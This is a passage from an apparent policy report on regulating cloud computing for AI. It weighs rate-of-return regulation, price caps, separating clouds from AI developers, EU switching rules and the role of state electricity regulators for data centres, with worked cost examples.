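In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that a company regulated in this way can gain by investing more than it needs to. If the allowed return is higher than what the company pays for its capital, then

extra profit = (allowed return − cost of capital) × rate base

The company can't change the first term until its next hearing, but it can enlarge the rate base by building.

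Suppose the capital in the example costs 8 per cent. The owner then makes an extra 1.5 per cent on $500 million, or $7.5 million a year. Its engineers propose to rewrite some software, at $10 million a year, so that 8,000 chips can do the work of 10,000. Customers would save $29.5 million a year in depreciation and return, nearly three times what the software costs. But the rate base would fall to $400 million and the owner's extra profit to $6 million, so the owner does better by buying all 10,000 chips.

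Electricity companies face this choice regularly. Knowledge Problem argues that digital tools could get more out of the existing grid more cheaply than building new wires, but that they receive little attention because they don't expand the rate base. *The Power of Accounting* (2025) tests whether utilities respond to this incentive. It finds that after an American accounting change allowed companies to treat some cloud computing costs as an investment, utilities became more likely to ask regulators to put those costs in the rate base, and more likely to get permission. This shows that managers pay attention to which spending earns a return, but not that they bought more computing than they needed. Studies of power companies in the 1970s disagreed about whether the Averch–Johnson effect was large enough to detect.

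The effect weakens the case for using utility regulation to slow AI development. A cloud company with a regulated return would have a reason to build clusters and little reason to use them sparingly, and it could borrow at lower interest rates because its income would be safer. A regulator could require approval for every large investment, but the approval requirement would then be what limited building, and a government could impose it by licensing clusters without regulating prices. Setting the return below the cost of capital would also discourage building, but it would leave ordinary customers short of computing power while companies such as Meta kept building for themselves.

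The effect would probably be weaker for a cloud company than for a power company. Electricity customers have to pay for an unnecessary substation, but cloud customers billed for unnecessary chips can switch providers, unless the law has given their current provider an exclusive territory.

### Who pays if demand falls?

Investors call an asset *stranded* when it can no longer earn back what it cost. Knowledge Problem argues that rate-of-return regulation can handle ordinary forecasting errors, but not demand so uncertain that nobody can sensibly estimate the odds. This risk became easier to see in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips after years in which investors took demand for granted. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic returned some of its rented chips, and SpaceX cut its hourly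 rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (which include the B200 and B300) from $15.50 to about $11.

Regulation would turn such a fall in demand into a price increase. If customers in the first example used the chips only 60 per cent of the time, the company would have to spread the same costs over fewer hours, and the regulated price would rise from $2.82 to $3.76. Households accept such increases from an electricity company because they have no choice, but cloud customers would move to a competitor whose price had dropped, so the right to charge more would be worthless to the company. If it matched the competitor's price of $2, it would collect $105 million of the $197.5 million it was allowed.

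Without regulation, the contract determines who takes the first loss. A customer with a five-year commitment generally has to keep paying for chips it doesn't need, and gets a lower price for accepting that risk. If the customer can leave on ninety days' notice, the owner bears the risk instead. Even the largest commitments protect the owner only if the customer can pay. If Anthropic failed to pay for its $80 billion of orders with Nscale and Lambda, both companies would have to find other tenants for the machines, probably when other owners were also looking for tenants.

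Debt spreads the loss to lenders. If a neocloud borrowed $400 million of the $500 million at 9.25 per cent and repaid the principal in equal parts over five years, it would owe $80 million of principal and $37 million of interest in the first year. With another $50 million in operating costs, it would need $2.38 per chip-hour at 80 per cent use to break even on cash. At $2, it would be $27 million short. The shareholders would lose their money first. The lenders could then seize the chips, but the low rental price that left the neocloud unable to pay would also have reduced the chips' value.

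If a government promised cloud companies a regulated return, it would have to move this risk to customers who couldn't switch providers or to taxpayers. It could do so by giving each company an exclusive territory or by guaranteeing its income with public money. Either would be a poor bargain, because the industry's investors have so far been willing to take the risk themselves.

### Lighter controls

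Few of the people who call the cloud a utility want this formula. Ramzanali's sample bill regulates discounts and disclosure but gives no one the power to set prices. The Open Markets Institute asks for "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms", which a regulator could enforce without calculating a rate base.

The closest thing to full price control is a bill introduced in the Vermont General Assembly, *An act relating to the Cloud Computing Public Utility Act* (2026). Providers above a certain size would file their prices and terms with the state's utility commission, which could change any that were not "just and reasonable". The bill presumes that the market is competitive and that prices in a competitive market are reasonable. The commission would have to write stricter price rules only if it found otherwise after a hearing. It could also, at any time, cap the price of basic services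 for groups such as small businesses and non-profits.

These steps are in a sensible order, but the bill would probably not reach AI clusters. It covers "mass-market retail" services whose customers don't control the servers or operating systems. But a developer that rents thousands of chips usually controls its own operating systems and negotiates its own contract.

*Published tariffs* are the mildest control. Nie and colleagues credit open rate schedules and standard accounts with ending the railways' secret deals, but secret rebates continued after railways were required to publish their rates in 1887, and in 1903 Congress passed another law to punish any departure from the published rate. Advertised prices for computing also differ from what buyers pay. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29 per cent above the $2.74 in the index of actual transactions,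 according to EconoTimes. A start-up would learn little about what its rivals pay from a list of advertised prices.

Publishing the real prices could push them up. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, apparently because each seller could now see when a competitor undercut it. A regulator could avoid this by collecting prices confidentially and publishing only averages.

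A law could ban secret discounts and still let providers charge less for longer commitments, as long as anyone who makes the same commitment gets the same terms. Customers who commit for five years pay between a quarter and a half of CoreWeave's short-term price, and much of the difference reflects the lower risk to the provider. If the law forced providers to charge everyone the same, long-term customers would pay more or providers would stop offering the short rentals that universities and start-ups need.

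*Price caps* avoid the Averch–Johnson effect. Britain adopted them when it privatised its telephone company in 1984. The regulator lets prices rise each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage, X, that stands for expected savings:

this year's cap = last year's cap × (1 + inflation − X)

If a regulator lowers the price cap by X per cent a year, a company that cuts its costs by more than X keeps the difference until the next review, so it has no reason to buy equipment it doesn't need. But X is hard to choose because rents fall unevenly. H100 rents fell by about 30 per cent a year between the shortage of 2023 and October 2026, and nearly all of the fall came before mid-2025. An X of 30 would have been too low at first and ruinous for providers afterwards. Rents for chips of the same generation can also move in opposite directions. In the last full week of November, the rent for a B200 rose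 while the rent for a B300 fell.

*Wholesale access at regulated prices* would require large providers to sell capacity to smaller ones, which would compete for customers. Congress tried this with local telephone networks in 1996. The Vermont General Assembly's bill includes a modest version. It would require a provider to let competitors install their own equipment in its Vermont data centres, at filed rates that the commission could change. Competitors would share the building and the electricity supply but would still have to buy their own chips.

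Sharing the chips themselves would be harder to price. If a reseller could rent them at the five-year cost of about $20 million per megawatt and leave whenever it liked, it would pay half the $40 million that CoreWeave charges. It could keep the profit during a shortage and return the chips during a glut. A fair wholesale rule would have to tie the low price to a long commitment, which many small resellers couldn't afford.

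### The economists' objections

Economists have long objected that price control makes shortages worse. If the legal price is too low, customers want more computing power than providers have, and investors build less. Supporters can reply that high rents take some months to increase the supply of chips, and until then mostly move money from customers to owners. Over a longer period, the evidence better supports the economists, since the high rents of 2023 attracted many new neoclouds and prices then fell without a regulator.

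A second objection is that regulators know much less than the companies they supervise. Peskoe and Martin examined 40 cases in which electricity companies sought approval for special contracts with large customers (reported in S&P Global, 2025). State commissions frequently approved the contracts "in short and conclusory orders", partly because checking a company's figures is slow and expensive. Even with the larger budgets that supporters might propose, a cloud regulator would start without the century of practice that electricity commissions have had with equipment that changes slowly.

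Some critics cite the Federal Communications Commission's decision, around 1970, to keep data processing out of telephone regulation. *The Network Utility* (Werbach, 2011) treats the computer industry's success since then as a sign that the commission chose well. But computer companies grew up using telephone lines whose prices and terms the commission did regulate. The example therefore supports regulating a bottleneck and leaving alone the businesses that depend on it. Whether it supports regulating the cloud depends on whether the cloud is a bottleneck or one of those businesses.

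Some in India have also demanded price control for cloud services. CUTS's *Over Regulating Cloud Services* calls price control "not advisable" and recommends transparency.

Small customers may still need some protection during a shortage, and a regulator could provide it without estimating anyone's costs or deciding how long a chip lasts. It could require a provider to charge no more for small orders than, say, 20 per cent above its average price for large orders of the same chip and rental length. The provider might respond by raising its prices to large customers. Something like this happened after 1990, when Congress entitled the Medicaid health programme to drug makers' best prices and some other buyers lost their discounts. But large AI developers can take their business elsewhere, which would limit how much a cloud company could raise its prices. A regulator could also apply the rule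 only while chips were scarce.

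## Separating clouds from AI developers and making switching easier

A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer has a reason to give that developer the newest chips before rival developers get them. Neutrality and price rules leave that motive in place, so a regulator has to keep checking whether the provider has acted on it. *Structural separation* would remove the motive by barring one company from owning both businesses. A government could also make it easier for customers to leave a provider that treats them badly.

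The motive grows with the provider's stake. Let s be the provider's share of the developer's profits, G the extra profit the developer would make by getting a new cluster first, and D the extra rent a competing developer offers for the same cluster. A provider that cares only about its own profit will favour its partner when

s × G > D

If G is $1 billion, a provider with a 14 per cent stake would turn down up to $140 million in extra rent from the competitor, while one that owned the developer outright would turn down up to $1 billion. The conflict is therefore greatest when a cloud company builds leading models itself, as Google does.

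### Who has invested in whom

The table shows some of the main ties. Ramzanali gives the totals up to September 2025, and the later figures come from company announcements and press reports. Sums marked "up to" depend on conditions such as commercial targets.

| Investor | Recipient | Investment | Related deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Nearly $14 billion since 2019; about 27% of the company after its October 2025 reorganisation | OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
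| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion by 2025; up to $25 billion more from April 2026 | Anthropic to spend over $100 billion in ten years |
| Google | Anthropic | At least $2 billion by 2025, for 14%; up to $40 billion more from April 2026 | Anthropic to use up to a million TPUs |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion (November 2025) | Anthropic to buy $30 billion of computing |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion (February 2026) | OpenAI to add $100 billion to a $38 billion cloud contract |
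| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion (February 2026) | OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia's chips |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) | Anthropic to use Nvidia's chips in Microsoft's cloud |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | $2 billion (January 2026), after earlier investments | Nvidia to pay for capacity CoreWeave can't sell |
| Nvidia | Nebius | $2 billion (March 2026), after joining a $700 million funding round in 2024 | Nebius rents out Nvidia's chips |

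Much of this money returns to the investor. If Microsoft makes a 17 per cent profit on Anthropic's $30 billion order, it will recover its whole $5 billion investment even if the shares become worthless. The investment works partly as a discount for a large customer, and a start-up without such an investor pays the full price.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report of January 2025 found that the older partnerships included control rights, spending commitments and exchanges of information, in some cases confidential technical and financial details. The exchanges may matter as much as the money, because a cloud provider's engineers who learn how a customer trains its models can use that knowledge in the provider's own AI laboratory.

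These ties also affected where customers could buy a model. In September 2025, Ramzanali found that the hyperscalers' own model services offered the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only where the hyperscaler had a financial stake in the developer. Customers of other hyperscalers could still reach the models, but less conveniently. The pattern held two months later, when Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic and expanded its sales of Anthropic's models.

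The ties between clouds and AI developers have become less exclusive since the FTC report. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing orders first, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now take money from competing clouds. An investor in both gains less by favouring one over the other, but it still gains by favouring both over a newcomer.

Nvidia has a similar conflict because it sells chips to neoclouds and owns shares in some of them. In September 2025 it promised to pay for CoreWeave's unsold capacity through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave can show that promise to lenders and borrow more to buy Nvidia's chips. A neocloud without such a promise has to borrow on worse terms, and in a shortage it may also worry that Nvidia will serve CoreWeave first.

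### Where the line would fall

Ramzanali's sample bill would separate cloud providers, which offer infrastructure and platform services, from businesses that offer AI models, AI applications or finished software. Twelve months after the bill became law, a cloud provider could no longer own, control or hold a "beneficial interest" in one of those businesses. Nobody could work for both a cloud provider and such a business, even as a contractor. The provider could still build AI to run its own operations, such as a model that predicts when servers will fail, as long as it didn't offer that AI to customers.

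The ban is wider than it needs to be. It covers any business that merely "utilizes" AI or subscription software, so Amazon could not keep both its cloud and its online shop. That may be intentional, because Ramzanali also wants to stop conglomerates from using one product to sell another. But the exception for internal use mentions only AI, so a cloud provider that subscribed to another company's payroll software might break the law.

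The bill would also stop cloud companies from selling other developers' models. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, lets a hospital use Anthropic's models under the hospital's existing Amazon contract. Under the bill, Anthropic would have to sell to the hospital directly, and the hospital would have to vet a new supplier. Amazon has less reason to mistreat a developer it does not own, so a separation law could safely let Amazon keep selling such developers' models.

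The bill is too narrow on minority stakes. A provider counts as controlling a developer if it holds 25 per cent of the shares or has the right to 25 per cent of the profits. It has a beneficial interest if it can see sensitive competitive information or influence strategy. A 24 per cent stake without such access or influence would meet neither test, yet in the earlier example the provider would still gain $240 million by delivering its partner's cluster first. The bill's neutrality clause would forbid that favour, but a regulator would still have to detect it.

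American railways once used the same gap. In 1906 Congress barred them from carrying most goods they produced, mainly to separate them from coal mines. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company in which it merely owned shares, though later decisions narrowed the exception. In 1912 Congress also kept certain railways out of the shipping business, and in 1933 it separated ordinary banking from much of the securities business. Such rules were common until the 1970s.

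### Dividing Google

Google's parent, Alphabet, designs TPU chips, runs a cloud, builds the Gemini models and uses AI in its search engine, YouTube and Gmail. Under the sample bill, it would have to give up either the cloud or nearly everything else, so it would presumably turn the cloud into an independent company. Google's office software would stay with Alphabet because it is a finished application, even though Alphabet reports that software's revenue as part of Google Cloud.

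The bill has no rule about who may own a chip designer, so either company could take the TPU team. If the team joined the cloud company, Gemini's developers would have to compete with Anthropic for the next generation of TPUs as ordinary customers. If Alphabet kept the team, the new cloud company would get its chips from a competitor of its own customers, which would recreate the conflict one step earlier in the supply chain.

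Deciding who gets the existing machines would be even harder. The bill exempts private clouds, but it contains no method for dividing a data centre that serves both Google and outside customers. In the twelve months before the deadline, Alphabet could reserve its best clusters for Gemini and hand the rest to the new company. A regulator would need the power to approve the division, or outside developers could end up with fewer good chips than before.

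The Open Markets Institute would require only the dominant technology companies to sell their cloud businesses. That is better than Ramzanali's version, which has no minimum size. Under his version, SpaceX would have to sell xAI or stop renting its spare capacity to other developers. Stopping would be much simpler, and it would take a supplier away from the developers the law is supposed to protect.

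### What separation might cost

Common ownership has advantages, such as letting Google's chip designers find out which calculations the next Gemini model will need and plan for them years ahead. Supporters of separation can reply that independent companies also cooperate on chips, as OpenAI does with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic also trains models on Amazon's and Google's chips, but that example is weaker because both companies own shares in Anthropic.

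A separated cloud would also add its own profit margin. Suppose a chip-hour costs Google $2 to provide. Its AI developers will use every hour that is worth at least $2 to them. If an independent cloud charges $3, they will give up the uses worth between $2 and $3, even though those uses are worth more than they cost to provide. Economists call this *double marginalisation*. Companies usually avoid it by agreeing on a large volume at a low price, but Ramzanali's bill would ban volume discounts as well.

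Another objection is that separation would cut off money for AI developers. Amazon earns about 60 per cent of its operating profit from its cloud, according to Ramzanali, and cloud profits have helped pay for several of the investments in the table. Developers can raise money elsewhere. The Japanese investor SoftBank, for example, put $30 billion into OpenAI in the same round as Amazon and Nvidia. But replacing the cloud companies' money would be difficult while investors are worried about AI spending. A twelve-month deadline could make this worse by forcing several companies to sell large stakes at once.

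Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a break-up. Stock markets sometimes value a conglomerate at less than its parts would be worth separately. Some customers also avoid renting from a company that competes with them, and an independent AWS could win their business. Amazon might not need to find a buyer, because it could give its shareholders shares in the new company. But if the gain were obvious, one of the three companies would probably have tried this by now, unless its managers preferred to run a larger business.

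The most worrying objection is that developers would turn to private clusters, which the bill exempts. The owner of a private cluster has no customers to mistreat, but might leave spare chips idle or use them for less valuable work instead of renting them out. Large developers could afford to build their own clusters, but universities would have fewer places to rent computing power.

Britain tried a less drastic form of separation with its telephone network. In 2006 BT put its local lines into a division called Openreach, with separate management and a duty to serve BT's competitors on equal terms. Competitors complained that BT still influenced Openreach's investments, and the regulator later made BT turn Openreach into a legally separate subsidiary. Cloud companies are well placed for a similar arrangement because they already report cloud revenue separately, and Amazon's and Google's clouds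 have their own chief executives.

For now, a rule of this kind seems preferable to a forced sale. It could bar cloud staff from passing customers' information to the company's AI laboratory and require the laboratory to order chips through the same queue as everyone else. It should also ban contracts that stop a developer from renting elsewhere. The public evidence of harm is one FTC finding about a start-up that lost priority for scarce chips, which justifies close supervision but hardly justifies breaking up three of the world's largest companies. If that supervision showed that favouritism was common, the case for full separation would be much stronger.

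### Why moving an AI workload is hard

*Portability* means that a customer can take its data to another provider. *Interoperability* means that services from different providers can work together continuously. Ramzanali gives the example of a life-science company that keeps its main systems on Amazon, analyses its business on Microsoft's cloud, trains models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and runs them on Google's. The company would need interoperability every day but might need portability only once.

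When a developer switches clouds, the finished AI model is the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Its training data might fill ten petabytes, or 10,000 terabytes. Providers that still charge egress fees typically list prices from about 9 cents per gigabyte for small transfers to 5 cents for very large ones.

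The software that uses the chips is harder to move. Developers write much of it for Nvidia's CUDA system, while Google's and Amazon's chips have their own tools. Open-source programs such as PyTorch hide some of the differences, and Kubernetes gives clouds a common way to start and manage jobs. But engineers still have to tune a large training run for each kind of chip and the network that connects them. If a team gets 40 per cent of full speed from its old chips and only 25 per cent from equally powerful new ones, it will need 1.6 times as many chip-hours.

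Finally, the customer may have signed a long contract. The table estimates each cost for a developer that rents 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour:

| Obstacle | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Moving a two-terabyte model | $180, and under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second |
| Moving ten petabytes of data | $500,000, and nine days at the same speed |
| Running a $100 million training job at 25% of full speed instead of 40% | $60 million |
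| Leaving a five-year contract after two years | Up to $657 million in remaining rent |

The fee for moving ten petabytes is less than a day's rent for the cluster, so banning egress fees would barely help this developer. A film archive with the same amount of data but little computing might pay $200,000 a month for storage, and the fee would give it a good reason to stay with its provider. Portability rules therefore help ordinary cloud customers much more than the largest AI developers.

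Ramzanali's bill would make providers transfer a customer's data without charge and "without undue delay". NIST, the US standards agency, would list the types of service that must work across clouds and review the list every year. The bill goes too far by banning charges for any transfer out of a provider's cloud. A video company that sends films to millions of viewers would pay nothing for that traffic, and the provider would have to recover the cost from its other customers.

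The bill would help less if a customer has adapted someone else's AI model through a cloud service. The customer could take its own training examples to another provider. But the original provider could argue that the adapted model contains another company's trade secrets, and the customer might have to repeat the work on a different model.

### The EU Data Act

European law already covers much of this through the Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify a delay on technical grounds. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

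Under the Data Act, until 12 January 2027 providers may charge a departing customer no more than the provider's own cost of the move. After that date they may charge nothing for switching, including transferring the data out. A customer that uses two clouds at the same time gets less protection, because providers may still pass on the cost of moving data between them. The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a submission to the European Commission, criticises the Data Act for banning these charges only when a customer leaves entirely. The criticism is fair, because a customer that can cheaply move part of its work can test a smaller provider before relying on it.

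For infrastructure services, the old provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from the new one. It doesn't have to develop new technology or reveal trade secrets, so a developer that moves from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's chips will have to rewrite its own software. The Act also permits proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In the example above, the $500,000 fee would disappear, but much of the $657 million might remain. Courts will have to decide what counts as proportionate for a cluster that the provider could rent to someone else within weeks.

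### The inquiries into Amazon and Microsoft

The EU may soon add stricter rules for the two largest providers. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission can designate a company as a *gatekeeper* for a service that businesses need to reach their customers. The law normally relies on thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the EU, which suit social networks much better than cloud services, but the Commission can also designate a company that falls below them. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced inquiries into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, along with a third into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services.

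On 25 June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should both be designated. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their investment, their established customers and the cost of switching. It also concludes that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and that the two services seem to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. A year earlier, Britain's CMA had treated AI chips as a minor factor in cloud competition.

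Amazon replied that designation could discourage investment and innovation in Europe, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growing importance of Google's cloud and Gemini, according to TechSpot. Microsoft's complaint is reasonable for AI, where Google has more chips of its own and a leading model, but weaker for ordinary cloud services, where the CMA found Google far behind Amazon and Microsoft in Europe.

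The Commission has not yet made a final decision. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft was ready. November passed without an announcement. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cited two unnamed Reuters sources saying the designations were still coming. Once designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply.

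As gatekeepers, they would have to make switching easier and let business customers take their data with them. They also couldn't use those customers' private data to compete against them, which would address part of the conflict of interest that structural separation targets. But the DMA's duty to offer fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so Amazon could still give Anthropic priority over a European start-up for scarce chips. Filling this gap, which the Commission could do through its third inquiry, would help AI developers more than another rule about exit fees.

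Britain is moving more slowly. The CMA still relies on the two companies' voluntary promises for cloud services and has opened a formal case only on Microsoft's business software. If the EU acts first, British customers may still benefit, because a provider that builds switching tools for Europe can offer them in Britain at little extra cost.

### Europe's proposed cloud law

The EU is also trying to give customers more providers to switch to. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, puts three non-European companies' share of the European cloud market at more than 70 per cent. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission says the Data Act helps customers leave foreign providers but does not ensure that European ones can replace them.

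Under the proposal, the EU would define several levels of "sovereignty" for cloud services, based partly on whether a foreign government could obtain the data or interrupt the service. Member states would decide which level each public use needs. Public buyers could also favour bids that add more value in Europe, and governments would speed up the construction of data centres. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council of member states have an equal say in the decision.

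Supporters of sovereignty rules often cite a May 2025 incident in which, according to the Open Markets Institute, Microsoft cut off the email of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft has denied that it stopped serving the court itself. Either way, a foreign government's power over a cloud provider is a different problem from the provider's power over its customers, and a European company could lock in customers as firmly as Amazon.

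The institute had asked the Commission to use the new law against market power as well, by banning discriminatory prices and requiring common standards. The Commission explained that its proposal leaves the conduct of dominant companies to the DMA and switching to the Data Act. That division makes sense only if the Commission applies the DMA to cloud services, and it has not yet done so for any.

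The institute also doubts that Europe knows how much new capacity it needs. It reports that nobody at a Commission workshop in June 2025 could say how much computing Europe already had, and it wants providers to publish how many chips they have and how much of their capacity is in use. The Commission nevertheless aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would consider whether electricity is available when choosing sites, and it wants data-centre developers to share their plans with grid companies early enough to get connected on time.

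## Electricity regulators as gatekeepers for data centres

A developer that owns its chips and rents them to no one escapes nearly every rule for cloud providers, but it still needs electricity. In the United States, state utility commissions regulate the companies that supply it, not the data centres themselves. *The Hidden Regulators*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, draws on interviews in 12 states and lists five ways in which commissions affect data centres: they write rules, set rates, grant permits, review utilities' plans and give advice.

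### One project, from request to power

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300-megawatt data centre in Dominion Energy's Virginia service area. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the data centre would hold 150,000 to 200,000 AI chips and, by Jensen Huang's estimate, cost about $15 billion.

*The connection request.* A utility with an exclusive territory must generally serve anyone there who asks, so Dominion can't turn the developer away just because it dislikes the project. The developer may also ask several utilities at once to see which can connect it soonest. Martin and Peskoe (2025) warn in their Harvard study, *Extracting Profits from the Public*, that forecasters can then count the same data centre more than once. The Texas utility Oncor announced 82 gigawatts of potential data centres, equal to the whole Texas market's peak demand in 2024.

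In the grid study, engineers work out whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra power, and what Dominion must build if they can't. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites waits of five to seven years for large data centres. A project can therefore fail at this stage without anybody refusing it. Travis Kavulla, a former Montana regulator, has proposed allocating power by cost and efficiency instead of by place in the queue.

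*Deposits and proof of seriousness.* Under a 2025 Texas law, a customer seeking 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for the grid connection study, show that it controls the site and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The disclosure is probably more useful than the fee, which is trivial for a $15 billion project. Virginia requires much larger sums as collateral. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) puts the requirement at millions of dollars per megawatt, so the developer of such a project would have to pledge hundreds of millions. It also cites an estimate that up to half of the large data centres announced for 2026 may never be built.

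A *large-load tariff* sets special prices and conditions for very large electricity customers. Virginia's State Corporation Commission created one in November 2025 for customers that need 25 megawatts or more. These customers must sign contracts of at least 14 years and pay for much of their reserved capacity even if they never use it.

*New power plants.* If Dominion needs another plant to serve the project, it must persuade the commission that the plant is in the public interest. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) describes these proceedings as adversarial, with testimony from outside parties and a right to go to court. The commission can refuse the plant, approve it in phases, or later stop Dominion from charging customers for imprudent spending. Commissions have less say over new plants in states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, where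 independent companies build them.

Some states let the commission refuse the customer's contract as well. Under an Idaho law due to take effect in July 2026, a customer with a new load above 50 megawatts cannot get service until the commission approves its contract. The contract must pass a "no harm" test and make the customer pay its full share of the cost of new plants and lines. In Alabama the main utility has proposed that contracts take effect after 45 days unless the commission objects, so a slow or understaffed commission would let a project through rather than hold it up as it would in Idaho.

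### What a minimum payment is worth

Klaus and MacCarthy report that Virginia's large customers must pay at least 85 per cent of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60 per cent of their generation costs. The minimum for a year is therefore

12 × contracted kilowatts × (0.85 × monthly delivery charge + 0.60 × monthly generation charge)

Suppose, for illustration, that delivery costs $10 per kilowatt a month and generation $15, excluding fuel. The developer has contracted for 300,000 kilowatts, so its full bill is $90 million a year and its minimum is $63 million. If it shuts the data centre after five years, it owes $567 million over the remaining nine. Dominion would still receive $27 million a year less than the full bill, and other customers may have to cover that shortfall until someone else takes the capacity.

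The clause will deter a speculator who wants to hold a place in the queue, but it will do little to deter a developer that intends to build, because $63 million is about 0.4 per cent of the project's cost.

Contract length may matter more than the percentage. If Dominion builds a plant for this customer and writes it off evenly over 40 years, 65 per cent of the cost remains when the 14 years are up. After a five-year contract, 87.5 per cent would remain. The terms vary widely:

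| State | Customers covered | Shortest contract | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (Dominion) | 25 MW or more | 14 years | 85% of delivery, 60% of generation |
| Ohio (AEP) | Data centres above 25 MW | 12 years | 85% of reserved capacity |
| Pennsylvania (model proposed in 2025) | 50 MW, or 100 MW in aggregate | 5 years | 80% of contracted demand |
| Idaho | New loads above 50 MW | Set in each contract | Set in each contract |

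The Pennsylvania terms come from *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*, by Lindemann and Haynes, who help to run a national database of these rules. On 31 March 2026 the database held 51 approved tariffs and service rules and 26 awaiting approval. By 30 June the total had grown from 77 to 104, in 37 states, according to the Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* Regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, twice as many as in the previous seven years.

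Most of these tariffs are new, and experts told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that it was too soon to know whether they were working as intended. The main test will come when a large customer leaves early and its utility tries to collect what it is owed.

### Where federal authority begins

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission and wholesale sales between states. Dominion belongs to PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid across 13 states, so the Virginia project needs both a study under federal rules and a contract under state rules. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority.

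On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and the five other regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for connecting large customers or propose better ones. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders did not themselves change any tariff. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large customers, including the studies that determine which upgrades they need. FERC declined to decide how far its authority extends over the rest of the connection process.

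PJM, a regional grid operator, wanted to be able to cut power to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A state can still require a data centre to pay for its own generation, as Idaho does, but a grid operator will find it harder to impose such a rule across a region.

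PJM filed new proposals on 16 November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes a single one-year review that would study new power plants and large customers together. This would shorten one of the longest steps for the Virginia project, though Dominion would still need time to build any new lines. FERC aims to connect data centres faster. A state that wants to slow them down will have to do so by regulating contracts, power plants and land use, and can expect disputes with FERC over the limits of its authority.

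### How a discount reaches other customers' bills

Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on electricity rates for data centres. After a commission sets a utility's allowed revenue, it divides the total among groups of customers. If one customer pays less than it costs to serve, the others may have to pay the difference.

Suppose serving a data centre costs $200 million a year, but the utility offers a contract at $150 million to win it from a neighbouring state. At the next rate review, the utility asks to recover the other $50 million from its remaining customers, which comes to $50 each if spread over a million households. The utility still gains, because it earns a return on whatever it builds for the data centre. Martin and Peskoe found that utilities usually ask commissions to keep such contracts confidential, so consumer groups have trouble checking whether a discount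 exists.

A data centre can also shift costs to other customers without a special deal. Utilities often divide the cost of the grid according to how much power each large customer draws when demand is highest. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and has a peak of 10,000 megawatts, a data centre drawing 500 megawatts at the peak pays 5 per cent, or $50 million. If it predicts the peak and uses batteries to cut its draw from the grid to 100 megawatts, it pays about $10.4 million. Other customers pay the remaining $39.6 million for lines that already exist. They also benefit somewhat, because a lower peak can reduce power prices and the need for new lines, but these savings may be worth less than the costs the data centre has avoided.

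The study explains convincingly how costs can shift and why commissions may miss it, but it does not measure how much has shifted. It also dates from March 2025, before regulators had approved most of the tariffs meant to prevent such shifts.

### Do household bills go up?

A new customer can lower everyone's bills. If a utility's average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average falls when serving a data centre adds 8 cents of cost per kilowatt-hour and rises when it adds 12 cents.

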